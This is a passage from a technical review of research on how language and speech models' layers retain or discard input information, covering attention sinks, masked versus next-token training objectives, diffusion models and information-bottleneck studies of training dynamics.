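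The dip is also a poor explanation for the middle-layer low point that Rizwan and colleagues found with word-identity probes. Those probes read one token's vector at a time, and stretching the first token's vector doesn't by itself alter the others. It could affect them indirectly, because the long vector also changes attention, but the ablation tested only entropy, attention and vector length. Running word-identity probes on the altered model would show whether the long vector makes the input harder to read.

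Low entropy would be more informative if researchers left out the first token or rescaled all the vectors to the same length. It would then mean that a text's tokens point in similar directions, which would make them hard for a clustering method to tell apart, though not necessarily for a linear probe.

Even then, one would have to compare the result with the variety of the text. Skean and colleagues found that repeating tokens in a prompt lowered the entropy of the middle layers. A text that repeats one word has little variety, so low entropy in those layers need not mean the network has forgotten anything.

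### Whether next-token training requires the dip

The dip does not appear to be a bottleneck that next-token training requires, since some networks predict the next token well without one. Mamba's curve is flat, and some transformers also lack a dip.

Attention may be the reason. The weights of an attention head must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to add must still put its weight somewhere. Many heads put most of it on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. The value stored there is close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing to the running sum. In LLaMA3 8B, the sinks disappeared along with the long vector.

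*Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (Su, 2026) compares ordinary transformers with gated ones, in which a learned multiplier between 0 and 1 can switch off parts of an attention head's output. The models had about 450 million parameters and the same next-token objective. Averaged over layers, the first token received 25.8% of the attention in the ordinary model and 0.9% in the gated one. The gated model had no clear dip in the number of directions needed to cover 99% of the variance. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was slightly lower, at 14.64 compared with 14.79.

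This result weakens the argument that the objective causes the dip. Next-token training may encourage a dip in an ordinary transformer, but a small change to the architecture can remove it without making the predictions worse. The difference between Pythia and BERT is therefore not clear evidence about how much input information each objective discards, especially since the two models also differ in architecture, size and training text.

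Researchers disagree about whether the long vectors have a necessary function. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that changing how a network rescales its vectors can remove massive activations without removing attention sinks. Suppressing either one did not make language modelling worse, so the paper describes their overlap as incidental. To test whether massive activations arise because the running sum serves too many functions, *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave a model a separate, protected channel for its answer. The massive activations re-emerged in whichever representation the model decoded from, which the paper takes as evidence that they serve a purpose. Both findings could be true if massive activations are useful in some designs but unnecessary in others.

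Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026), in *Variable-Width Transformers*, changed the width of the layers instead. The layers in their models narrow until about three-quarters of the way through the network, then widen again. Entries that a narrow layer doesn't use bypass it and return unchanged when the network widens. At every size tested, these models had a lower loss than ordinary ones with the same number of parameters (2.726 compared with 2.751 at 2 billion parameters), and the vectors in their middle layers collapsed less. So middle layers can work well with fewer entries, and the network doesn't need to squeeze its vectors into a few directions to get the lower loss.

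### Mix, compress and refine

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use the long vector to divide next-token models into three stages:

1. **Mix**, up to about 20% of the network's depth. Attention is spread widely, and each position gathers context from many others.
2. **Compress**, from about 20% to 85%. The first vector is far longer than the rest, entropy is low and attention sinks largely stop the exchange of information between positions.
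3. **Refine**, the last 15%. The other vectors catch up in length, entropy rises, and heads attend to specific positions, such as a token itself or the one before it.

This division into stages competes with the one Voita and colleagues proposed and with the four stages of Lad and colleagues. Voita and colleagues based their stages on the information the vectors carry about the input and output, while the boundaries here depend on vector length and attention patterns.

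The account offers an explanation for why different tasks work best at different depths. Linear classifiers on frozen vectors were most accurate between 25% and 75% of the depth, mostly within the compress stage. Next-token predictions, read with the logit lens, kept improving up to the top layer, and in several models they improved most sharply in the refine stage. (The logit lens may exaggerate the late improvement, since it tends to miss earlier predictions.)

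But important changes happen inside the compress stage. On multiple-choice questions, logit lens accuracy stayed roughly flat until 40% to 60% of the network's depth and then rose steeply. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues acknowledge this delay but don't make it a separate stage because nothing happens to the first vector at that point. Still, that point may be the most important boundary in the network for when predictions form.

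It is also doubtful where the mix stage ends. In some models, including LLaMA3 8B, the long vector appears in the first layer, which would leave almost no layers for mixing. Yet when Csordás and colleagues skipped layers in the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, they found that layers throughout the lower half still affected the computations at later positions. Attention sinks may reduce the flow of information between positions, but they evidently don't stop it at 20% of the depth.

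Su found that an ordinary transformer followed the three stages but the gated model had no clear compress stage. Su suggests that the gates filter out a little irrelevant context at every layer, so the network doesn't need a separate range of layers to do this.

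## What happens when the objective is changed

The third claim of the hypothesis is that the training objective decides which details fade. Testing this requires changing only the objective, which is difficult because each objective is usually paired with a particular direction of attention. Voita and colleagues changed both at once when they compared a next-token model with a masked one. Many later comparisons, which use much larger networks, also change both, but some change only the target and keep the direction of attention fixed.

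### Paired models trained on the same text

For *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) trained 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion parameters. Models of the same size had the same architecture, and all were trained on the same text in the same order, up to about 100 billion tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned the models, training the whole network further on labelled examples, and tested them on 12 datasets. During fine-tuning, every model could attend in both directions, including those previously trained only from left to right.

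The table gives average scores for the models with 610 million parameters. The masked models had to restore 40% of the tokens. The last column is for a model that spent about the first quarter of its training on next-token prediction and the rest on masked prediction.

| Task | Masked | Next-token | Next-token, then masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 87.0 | 83.6 | 87.9 |
| Finding names in text | 92.2 | 92.7 | 93.1 |
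| Answering questions about a passage | 62.8 | 42.1 | 67.8 |
| Finding relevant documents | 79.6 | 76.2 | 79.9 |

These results largely support the conjecture that masked training produces better representations for other tasks, since it did better than next-token training on three of the four kinds of task. Voita and colleagues said this was because the next-token model has no access to the following words and loses information about the current one.

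The results are evidence against the explanation based on the current word. Whether a word is part of a name depends heavily on the word itself, so a next-token model that had discarded it should do badly at finding names. But the next-token and masked models scored within half a point of each other on this task at all three sizes. The masked models also saw only mask symbols at the positions they had to predict. The same was true of the 24-layer models that did well on other tasks without ever regaining the input word.

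The next-token models' lack of access to the following words is a better explanation. The largest gap is in answering questions, where the model has to relate a question to a passage. However, the next-token models had at most 1,000 steps of fine-tuning to learn to use the following words, so part of their disadvantage may come from the sudden change in attention. One dataset, ReCoRD, also accounts for much of the gap. It asks the model to fill a blank with a name from the passage, which resembles masked training, and the masked model scored 39.9 while the next-token model scored 0.4. On SQuAD, a more ordinary test of the same skill, they scored 77.8 and 69.4.

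The size of the advantage also depends on how many tokens masked training hides. Among the models with 1 billion parameters, the score for finding documents rose from 79.2 when training hid 20% of the tokens to 82.0 when it hid 50%. The next-token model scored 78.7, so the share of hidden tokens mattered about as much as the choice between the two objectives.

Next-token models learned faster at first. After 2,000 training steps, the next-token model with 610 million parameters scored 47.8 on document retrieval, while the masked model scored 30.6. By step 20,000, the masked model was slightly ahead. One likely reason is that a next-token model learns from every token in a text, while a masked model learns only from the hidden ones.

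### Switching objectives partway through

*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) compared the two objectives with much more training. Its Ettin models come in six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, with one masked and one next-token model at each size. The models in each pair have the same architecture and training text, and differ only in their objective and direction of attention. Each model was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, except for the largest pair, which used about a third as many.

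The researchers then trained each finished model on the other objective for another 50 billion tokens (fewer for the largest pair). The table gives the results for the models with 400 million parameters. MNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The last column is the average score on ten tests usually given to models that generate text, such as choosing a plausible ending for a story or answering trivia questions.

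| Training | MNLI | Finding documents | Generative tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 91.3 | 42.2 | 48.2 |
| Next-token | 88.2 | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| Next-token, then masked | 87.6 | 41.4 | 48.4 |
| Masked, then next-token | 89.4 | 39.7 | 49.1 |

The masked model again did better on the tasks that involve representing a text, even against a larger next-token model. The masked model with 150 million parameters scored 89.2 on MNLI, compared with 88.2 for the next-token model with 400 million.

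The switched models reveal a separate effect of the starting point. On MNLI, the models that began with masked training stayed ahead of those that began with next-token training, whichever objective came last. On finding documents, the most recent objective mattered more, and models that ended with masked training did better. Both patterns held at all six sizes. On the generative tests, neither order of switching matched the model with 400 million parameters that had trained on next-token prediction throughout. (These tests put masked models at a disadvantage, because they have to produce text by filling in mask symbols at the end of the prompt.)

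The final objective doesn't fully determine what a network can do, since two models that both finished training on next-token prediction had different strengths. The largest model that switched from masked to next-token training scored 37.0 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while the one that had only predicted next tokens scored 27.0. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that require written answers, the model that switched scored 18.9 and the other scored 32.0.

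The two studies had different results on whether a next-token model can catch up with a masked model. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also continued training their finished models, for up to 22,000 steps of masked prediction. The model that had started with next-token prediction rose from 75.5 to 84.0 on MNLI, while the one trained only with masked prediction rose from 82.6 to 83.3. In the Ettin models, the same kind of switch left the MNLI score well below that of the masked model.

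Weller and colleagues attribute this to the smaller amount of training in the other study, since next-token models are strongest early in training. The length of training after the switch, relative to the training before it, may also matter. Judging by their training settings, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used about 52 billion tokens after the switch, more than half as many as before it. Weller and colleagues used almost the same number, but this was only about 2.5% of the earlier training. A network may be harder to change after very long training on one objective. This explanation is uncertain because the two studies also differed in their text and in how they set up masked prediction after the switch.

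Neither study measured how much of the input word could still be recovered at each layer. Fine-tuning also changes the vectors, so the scores reflect both what a network's layers contained beforehand and how well it adapts to the task. The comparisons show that the objective, together with the direction of attention, affects which tasks a network is good for, but not which details each network forgot.

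### A diffusion model that began as a next-token model

Diffusion language models offer a closer look at individual layers. They learn to restore whole corrupted sequences and write by starting from a row of mask symbols and filling it in over many steps. Each position can attend to the text on both sides. Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, studied three models:

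- **LLaDA**, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch.
- **Qwen2.5**, a next-token model with 7 billion parameters.
- **Dream**, a diffusion model whose training started from the weights of Qwen2.5.

For each token, they measured the cosine similarity between its vectors in neighbouring layers, which is 1 if a layer leaves the vector's direction unchanged. In LLaDA, the similarity stayed above 0.95 through roughly the first 13 of 32 layers and then fell, with the largest drop in the last eight. Qwen2.5's layers noticeably changed the vectors' direction from early in the network. Dream closely followed Qwen2.5, even though it was last trained with the same kind of objective as LLaDA.

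The researchers also skipped layers to see whether the models needed them. They chose the layers that changed the vectors least, but never skipped two in a row. With six layers skipped, LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 79% to 74%, while Qwen2.5's fell from 62% to 4%. Accuracy fell from 80% to 3% for the version of Dream trained to follow instructions.

Goel and colleagues suggest that diffusion training made Dream somewhat more robust than Qwen2.5. But they base this on comparing Dream without instruction training to Qwen2.5 with it. When both models had instruction training and each was missing four layers, Dream kept a smaller share of its original score than Qwen2.5 on all four maths and programming tests. On this evidence, diffusion training did not give Dream any of LLaDA's robustness.

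Dream counts against a strong version of the third claim, that the current objective alone determines how a network's layers behave. Dream's objective and direction of attention both changed, but the profile of its layers hardly did. In the Ettin models' MNLI results, the effect of the original objective also outlasted a change of objective.

The contrast between LLaDA and Qwen2.5 is weaker evidence about the objective because the models also differ in developer, training text, size and number of layers. There was no diffusion model trained from random weights with Dream's architecture and training text, so the comparison can't show how far Dream would have moved towards LLaDA's profile without the influence of Qwen2.5.

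Goel and colleagues acknowledge that cosine similarity doesn't measure information. If a layer adds an update that is at right angles to a vector and a third as long, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is 1/√(1 + 1/9), or about 0.95. A layer on LLaDA's plateau could therefore add a lot of context or obscure a detail of the input.

Neighbouring positions in LLaDA also had very similar vectors in the early layers, while in the other two models the vectors changed a lot from one token to the next. The researchers interpret this as a sign that LLaDA's vectors represent the whole sequence. Another possible explanation is that all the positions LLaDA has yet to fill in hold the same mask symbol, so their vectors start out nearly alike.

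### Reading the missing word from a diffusion model

Lu (2026), in *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, trained linear probes on LLaDA's top layer while the model restored hidden words in short Wikipedia passages. The experiment compares that layer across the 32 steps in which the model fills in the text. Because the probes tried to identify the missing word, the results concern how a prediction develops, not how the network forgets its input.

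| What the probe identifies | First step | Last step |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 57.9% | 60.2% |
| Broad category of meaning | 59.8% | 62.3% |
| Exact word | 13.4% | 15.5% |

The part of speech was much easier to read than the exact word at every step. All three scores rose by only about two points after the first step, so most of what the probes could detect was already there. This gives little sign that the model identifies the part of speech first and the word later.

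A simpler explanation also exists for the large gap, since the probe for exact words had to choose among about 3,400 words, and a third of the correct answers never appeared in its training examples. On words it had seen, it was right 23.4% of the time, and the correct word was among its top ten guesses 51.7% of the time.

The model's own predictions suggest that the probe's 15.5% understates how much information about the exact word the top-layer vectors contain. The prediction head reads from the same layer, and in one run Lu recorded the step at which the model made its final choice for each word. More than 60% of the words chosen at the first step were correct, as were about 30% of those chosen at steps 5 to 9.

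LLaDA also settled on numbers, nouns and verbs slightly earlier than on function words such as "the". In next-token models, the tuned lens can decode a determiner many layers before a noun. These results don't conflict, because the first is an order across generation steps and the second is an order across layers. An order found across steps can't be assumed to hold across layers, or vice versa.

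### Changing the target in speech models

Many speech models fill in masked stretches of sound and can attend in both directions, so researchers can compare different targets while keeping the direction of attention the same. For example, the upper layers return towards the input less in HuBERT, which predicts labels from a middle layer of another model, than in wav2vec 2.0. The smaller versions of both models learned from the same 960 hours of recorded speech.

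The two models also differ in which layers make information about the content of speech easiest to find. According to *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models*, information about words and phones (individual speech sounds) peaks in the middle layers of wav2vec 2.0 and then declines, while in HuBERT it is concentrated in higher layers. This makes sense if the top layers are specialized for the training target, because wav2vec 2.0 has to identify a stretch of sound, while HuBERT has to predict a label that already reflects some linguistic content.

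The two models also use different forms of loss. wav2vec 2.0 picks the right answer from among wrong ones, while HuBERT assigns each stretch of sound to a category. But HuBERT's development suggests that the target matters more than the form of the loss. HuBERT trains in rounds, with labels that come first from clusters of simple sound features and then, in each later round, from clusters of the previous model's internal vectors. The form of the loss stays the same, but the layer with the most phonetic information was lower in the first-round model than in the later one.

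*Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0* (2025) found that with each round, the vectors correlated more strongly with phonemes and words and less strongly with the speaker's identity. To check whether longer training was the cause, the study included a wav2vec 2.0 model trained for 500,000 updates, the same number as two rounds of HuBERT combined. Its vectors still resembled those from HuBERT's first round.

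In the title, "training objective" means the form of the loss, so the title doesn't contradict the hypothesis. The new labels in each round change what the network has to predict, which is the target Y in the information bottleneck, so the result supports the third claim. The loss of speaker information also resembles the transcript example in the original bottleneck paper.

Another way to change the target is to keep training the same network on a different task. *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* compared wav2vec 2.0 before and after fine-tuning it to transcribe speech. The top layers changed the most. Their representations no longer moved back towards the input, and in the larger model they became better at identifying words. One version of the experiment pretrained and fine-tuned the smaller model on the same 960 hours of speech, with transcripts added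 for fine-tuning, so new recordings can't explain the change in that model.

The old objective could also interfere with the new one. When the researchers reset the top three layers of the smaller model to random weights before fine-tuning it on ten minutes of transcribed speech, it got 44.1% of words wrong, compared with 49.0% without the reset. With ten hours of transcribed speech, resetting just the top layer lowered the error only from 11.3% to 10.9%. A network evidently needs enough new training to overcome what its top layers learned before.

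Starting weights may also explain an odd result in the comparison of speech models. FaST-VGS was trained to match spoken descriptions with pictures, which does not obviously require reconstructing the input. Yet the representations in its upper layers became somewhat more similar to the input again. The researchers found this hard to explain, but FaST-VGS started from a trained wav2vec 2.0 model and may have inherited the pattern from it, as Dream seems to have inherited its profile from Qwen2.5.

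### An experiment that changes only the target

He, Li and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the training target more strictly in *Cluster Assignments in Soft Targets Shape Speech Representations* by training pairs of networks with the same architecture, starting weights, recordings, order of examples and masked positions. The model, S-JEPA, learns to predict how likely each short slice of sound is to belong to each of 100 clusters.

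Suppose the correct target for a slice is 70% for cluster 12, 20% for cluster 40 and 10% for cluster 7. The altered target keeps 70% for cluster 12 but assigns the 20% and 10% to randomly chosen clusters. This preserves the most likely cluster and the three probability values, and removes only the information about which other clusters the sound resembles.

He and colleagues then trained linear probes on the upper three of the network's six layers. The table shows the advantage of the original targets in three runs with different starting weights. "Change in the sound" is how the sound's spectrum was changing at that moment, minus whatever the researchers could predict from the current sound and its labels.

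| Property | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the sound (R²) | +0.026 | +0.025 | +0.017 |
| Identity of the phone (percentage points) | +1.55 | +0.12 | +1.07 |

The probes did better with the original targets in every run, and scores tended to rise as the researchers restored the original targets for a larger share of the slices. The target therefore affects which details of the input are easy to read, even details that aren't part of the target. The third claim predicts this effect, but the effect is small.

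It's also not certain that the networks with altered targets discarded these details because they were no longer useful. A network can predict the random assignments only by memorising them, so they add noise to training and may have made the networks learn less in general. A test with targets that are equally predictable but depend on different details would distinguish between these explanations.

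In one run, He and colleagues stopped altering the targets and trained both networks normally for another 100,000 updates, ten times as many as before. The difference between the networks on the change in the sound shrank from 0.026 to 0.005, but the difference on phone identity remained at 1.77 points. An early target can therefore have a lasting effect, although each network also generated its own targets from its vectors during this later training, which may have helped preserve the difference.

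### Targets that have little to do with language

*How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn* (2022), by Alajrami and Aletras, qualifies these results. They trained versions of BERT to predict different targets at selected positions. Some targets were linguistically motivated, such as the missing word. Others were only the word's first character, a number calculated from the codes of its characters, or a random label. If the target largely determined what a network represents, these last three targets should produce much poorer representations of language.

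The differences between objectives were small. In one set of results for a smaller model, accuracy at identifying a linguistic property ranged from 79.6% to 87.8% across all five objectives and eight layers. Within any one layer, the best and worst objectives differed by at most 5.5 percentage points.

This finding limits what probes of linguistic properties can show. Even training on random labels leaves the input words in the running sum, and a trained probe may work out their grammatical properties from them. Zhang and Bowman's untrained networks did well at tagging parts of speech for a similar reason. Networks with similar probe accuracy can therefore have learned very different things.

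Ordinary training doesn't penalise a network for keeping irrelevant details. The first character of "walked" reveals little about the word's grammar, but a network trained to predict that character can still keep the rest of the word in its vector. The target may affect whether a network keeps the exact input word, as in the 24-layer masked models, more than whether a probe can find general properties such as parts of speech.

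### Target, attention, data and starting weights

The table shows which factors differed between the models in each comparison.

| Comparison | Target | Attention direction | Training data | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired masked and next-token models | Different | Different | Same | Random |
| LLaDA and Qwen2.5 | Different | Different | Different | Random |
| Dream and Qwen2.5 | Different | Different | Dream had more | Dream started from Qwen2.5 |
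| Smaller wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT | Different | Same | Same | Random |
| S-JEPA with original and altered targets | Different | Same | Same | Identical |
| BERT with five objectives | Different | Same | Same | Random |

Three of these comparisons keep the direction of attention fixed. Two of them, S-JEPA and BERT, also keep the form of the loss fixed, and in those the target had only a modest effect on what probes could recover. The differences between wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT were clearer, perhaps because their targets come from very different levels of processing. The influence of starting weights is clearest in Dream and in the Ettin models that switched objectives.

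None of the comparisons changes only the direction of attention. The closest is the one with Ettin models that switched from next-token to masked prediction. These models still predicted each hidden token from the vector at the position before it, as a next-token model does, but they could now use the text on both sides. At 400 million parameters, the switch closed about two thirds of the gap with the masked model in finding documents. Extra training doesn't explain the gain, because the masked model of the same size got worse at this task after the same amount of extra training on next-token prediction. Seeing both sides therefore seems to help even when a vector doesn't have to represent the word at its own position, although masking the input may also have contributed.

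The direction of attention could affect forgetting as well as transfer, because only a model that attends in both directions can recover a lost word from later positions. Recovery in the top layers may therefore require both a training target that rewards it and attention in both directions. To separate the two effects, researchers could train a left-to-right model to output the current word at some positions, then compare it layer by layer with a bidirectional model that has the same targets.

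## Forgetting over the course of training

A separate claim, about training time rather than depth, is that a network first learns to predict its targets and then loses information about its input as training continues. Researchers test this by comparing versions of the same network saved at different points in training.

### The two training phases of 2017

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported this pattern in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. Their inputs were the 4,096 possible strings of 12 binary digits, and the target was a yes-or-no label. The strings fall into 64 groups, and the label depended only on the group, so a network could reduce the 12 bits of input to at most 6 without harming its predictions.

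Researchers trained 50 small networks from different random weights and estimated the information in each layer by dividing every neuron's output range into 30 intervals. The layers gained information about the label for the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training examples), then lost information about the input for most of the remaining 10,000 or so.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this loss to the randomness of training. Each update to the weights uses a small sample of the training examples. Early on, different samples produced mostly similar updates. After about 350 epochs, the errors were small, and the updates varied so much from sample to sample that they resembled random noise. They argued that this noise makes the weights wander among settings that still predict well, and that this favours layers that retain less information about the input.

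They also believed that compression was largely why networks could avoid overfitting, or learning accidental features of the training examples. But when they trained on only 5% of the inputs, the layers lost information about the label as well as the input in the second phase.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby looked for the same phases in a larger task, classifying images of handwritten digits. They found that the updates became noisy there too and treated this as sufficient for compression, without measuring the information.

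### The role of the activation function

A year later, *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment with the original code and got the same result. It then changed the activation function, which each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. The 2017 networks used tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The new networks used ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer.

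For example, suppose a neuron multiplies its input by a weight and applies tanh, and two inputs have the values 2 and 3. With a weight of 0.1, the outputs are 0.20 and 0.29, which fall into different intervals. If training increases the weight to 3, the outputs become 0.99999 and 0.99999997, which both fall into the top interval. The estimate then treats the two inputs as identical, although their outputs still differ. With ReLU, the outputs would go from 0.2 and 0.3 to 6 and 9, which are easier to tell apart.

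Saxe and colleagues also tested whether randomness in the training updates causes compression and whether compression helps networks do well on new examples. When they removed the randomness by using all the training examples in every update, tanh networks compressed about as much as before. A tanh network trained on 30% of the inputs compressed even though it overfitted, while some networks without activation functions did well on new examples and never compressed. Alomrani (2021) adds in *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* that some networks are reversible by design, so they can't lose information about their input, yet they perform about as well as the best ordinary networks.

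In another experiment, Saxe and colleagues gave a network 100 inputs, of which only 30 affected the target. The total information about the inputs did not fall during training. But information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, while information about the 30 relevant ones increased.

A network can therefore forget details its target doesn't require while its total information about the input grows. Voita and colleagues' hypothesis is about which details are lost, so this result is closer to it than the 2017 result is. It is also evidence against a separate compression phase, because the network lost information about the irrelevant inputs while it was learning to use the relevant ones.

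### Replies with other estimators

The intervals that Saxe and colleagues used for ReLU may have hidden some compression. ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so the researchers set the intervals by the largest output anywhere in the network during training. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) found that the largest outputs could differ a hundredfold between layers and epochs. All of a layer's outputs could then fall into the lowest interval, even as they changed.

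Chelombiev and colleagues instead chose new intervals for every layer and epoch, so that each interval held the same number of distinct outputs. On the 2017 task, some ReLU networks now compressed, some only gained information about the input, and others did neither, although they differed only in their random starting weights. Averaged over 50 networks, the information hardly changed. Adding a penalty on large weights, a common way to prevent overfitting, made the ReLU networks compress on average too.

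In these experiments, only compression in the last layer went with better accuracy on new examples. *The learning phases in NN* (2022) cites later work by Lorenzen and colleagues that also found consistent compression only in the output layer. This compression may reflect little more than the classifier's growing confidence. As its predictions become more confident, its outputs approach one fixed pattern per class, so their values fall into fewer intervals.

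Another reply dealt with the problem that mutual information is constant or infinite in a network without noise. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe experiments in which researchers added noise to every neuron, during and after training, which made the information finite and dependent on the weights. In a small tanh network on the 2017 task, information about the input again fell over a long period. Inputs with the same label had gathered into tight clusters, where the noise made them hard to tell apart.

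The interval method detects the same clustering in networks without noise. With very small intervals, the estimate stayed at about 12 bits, the maximum, in every hidden layer and almost every epoch. So training brought the original networks' representations of similar inputs closer together without making them identical. Some networks did better on new examples when training suppressed this clustering.

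*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) reviewed 20 studies of this kind. Five found no compression, and nine had inconsistent results. Geiger argues that results from different estimators aren't directly comparable, and that the reported compression often reflects vectors shrinking or clustering.

Estimators don't explain all of the disagreement. Two of the studies used networks whose neurons can take only two values, which makes mutual information finite. One found that all layers gained information about the target while losing information about the input. The other, which used neurons that were also partly random, calculated the information exactly and found that both kinds of information rose throughout training, even with a penalty meant to encourage compression.

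### An estimator for large language models

These experiments all used classifiers, many of them tiny. In April 2026, Conklin and colleagues extended the claim to next-token models with billions of parameters in *Learning is Forgetting*. (They describe the 2017 result as coming from images of handwritten digits, but it came from the task with 12 binary digits.)

The clustering method of Voita and colleagues would have required a separate set of clusters for every layer of every saved version. For the largest model, that would have meant 64 layers and about 150 versions. Conklin and colleagues used a faster method, called soft entropy, which replaces the clusters with fixed random directions:

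1. They ran the model on 10,000 samples of web text, each up to 512 tokens long, and rescaled every token's vector to length 1.
2. They drew 100 random directions and calculated the cosine between each vector and each direction.
3. They turned each vector's 100 cosines into positive weights that sum to 1, with the most weight on the closest directions. Each vector is thus shared among many directions, whereas k-means would put it in a single cluster.
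4. For each layer, they averaged these weights over all tokens and calculated the entropy of the result. They divided it by the highest possible value, so that it lies between 0 and 1.
5. They did the same for each token identity separately, using, for example, only the vectors at "is".

After averaging the entropies over all layers, they calculated the information about the input as

I(X;Z) = H(Z) − Σ P(x) H(Z|X = x)

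where H(Z) is the entropy for all tokens together, H(Z|X = x) is the entropy for token x alone, and P(x) is how often x occurs.

Suppose there are only two directions and two equally common tokens, "is" and "dog". Early in training, vectors at "is" have average weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and vectors at "dog" have 0.1 and 0.9. The average over both tokens is 0.5 and 0.5, which gives an entropy of 1. The entropy for each token is 0.47, so the information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. If the weights later become 0.7 and 0.3 for "is" and the reverse for "dog", each token's entropy rises to 0.88, and the information falls to 0.12.

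Conklin and colleagues calculated information about the output in the same way, but grouped the vectors by the token that follows. They also used longer contexts, grouping vectors by the current token and up to three before it, or by up to four tokens after it. They included later tokens because training adjusts each vector to help with predictions at later positions as well as its own. Most sequences of four tokens are rare, so the estimates for them are less reliable.

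### Expansion and compression in OLMo 2

Conklin and colleagues studied OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters, whose developers published versions from throughout training. In the 7B model, the vectors first gained information about the output. Then, around the time the prediction loss began to level off, they started to lose information about the current token, while their information about the next token stayed about the same.

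With three or four tokens of context, information about both the preceding and the following text fell in the second phase. The researchers suggest that this is because both come from the same kind of text, whereas an image and its label are very different. Any passage that follows one position also precedes a later one, so it is hard to compress information about one without also compressing information about the other.

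The 32B model also expanded and then compressed. Conklin and colleagues compare each model with a bound where information about the output equals information about the input. The two larger models moved towards this bound. The 1B model expanded, but then fluctuated and slowly moved away from the bound.

The two phases also appeared in the 7B model when the researchers used other texts, or 50 directions instead of 100. Models from other developers followed this pattern less closely. SmolLM2 1.7B behaved much like the 1B OLMo model. In the Pythia family, size had the opposite effect, as the 1.4B model compressed while the 6.9B model was still expanding late in training.

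Conklin and colleagues suggest that the larger Pythia model, with 6.9B parameters, had not trained for long enough to compress. All Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for even the smallest OLMo 2 model. If so, whether a model compresses depends on how much it trains relative to its size. The Pythia comparison fits this explanation, since the two models differ in size but not in amount of training. However, the researchers didn't test whether the 6.9B model would start to compress with more training.

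The Pythia result also appears to conflict with Li and Subramani's probes, which became less accurate at identifying dictionary words over most of the same 6.9B model's training. The two methods measure different things, since a linear probe can use small differences between vectors that 100 random directions would miss. But the disagreement is a reason not to treat either curve as a direct measure of how much the model has forgotten.

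### The link with benchmark scores

Conklin and colleagues then compared 47 finished models from six families, using their average scores on six benchmarks that include mathematics, science questions and instruction following. The table gives the rank correlation between these scores and each measure, with vectors grouped by single tokens. The last measure is how much information a model's vectors contain about which of two answers to the same prompt human raters preferred.

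| Measure | Correlation with benchmark scores |
|---|---|
| Information about the current token | −0.38 |
| Information about the next token | 0.08 |
| Ratio of output to input information | 0.52 |
| Information about human preferences | 0.76 |

Models that held less information about the current token thus tended to perform better, and the ratio predicted performance better than either of its parts. In better models, a larger share of the information was also about the preceding few tokens. This fits the idea that a useful vector represents a word in its context more than the word alone.

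The correlations are moderate, though. A rank correlation of 0.52 means that the ratio accounts for about 27% of the variation in the models' ranks. The ratio was also nearly uncorrelated (0.07) with scores on the one benchmark that tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

The comparison can't show that compression made the models better. The models also differed in their training text and methods, which could affect both the ratio and the scores, and models from the same family tend to be trained alike. A stronger test would train otherwise identical models with and without a reward for a higher ratio. In the earlier research on small classifiers, experiments that directly manipulated compression or clustering weakened the case for a link with performance. Conklin and colleagues propose using the ratio to decide when to stop training, but they have not yet tested this.

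### How much the estimate can detect

Rescaling every vector to length 1 means that the very long first vector, which causes the dip in singular-value entropy, counts no more than any other vector here, so it can't produce the fall in the same way. But the estimate also misses anything a model stores in a vector's length. Conklin and colleagues consider this acceptable because some research suggests that length mostly reflects how common a word is.

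The estimate is also coarse because it reduces each vector to 100 weights, although the vectors of the 32B model have 5,120 entries. Even if each vector belonged to exactly one direction, the directions could convey at most log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, whereas telling 50,000 equally common tokens apart takes 15.6 bits. A fall in the estimate may mean that the vectors of different tokens have moved closer together, or that vectors for the same token have spread out because they now depend more on context, as in the example with "is" and "dog". In the second case, a good probe might still identify the token.

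Conklin and colleagues grouped vectors by at most four tokens, although the models could use up to 512. These four tokens accounted for most of the information they measured, but the estimate can't show what happens to information about earlier text. A model might forget the exact current word while retaining more about a name from the previous paragraph.

The bound is also simplified because the next token in real text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect representation may need more than one bit about the input for each bit about the output. In Chedid's example, keeping two contexts apart takes 1 bit about the input and provides only 0.53 bits about the next token, but merging them would make the predictions worse.

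Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that the exact bound can lie below their line. They could calculate the bound only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens, because the calculation did not converge for larger ones. Closeness to the line is therefore a relative score, and the paper's phrase "optimal compression" overstates what the calculation shows.

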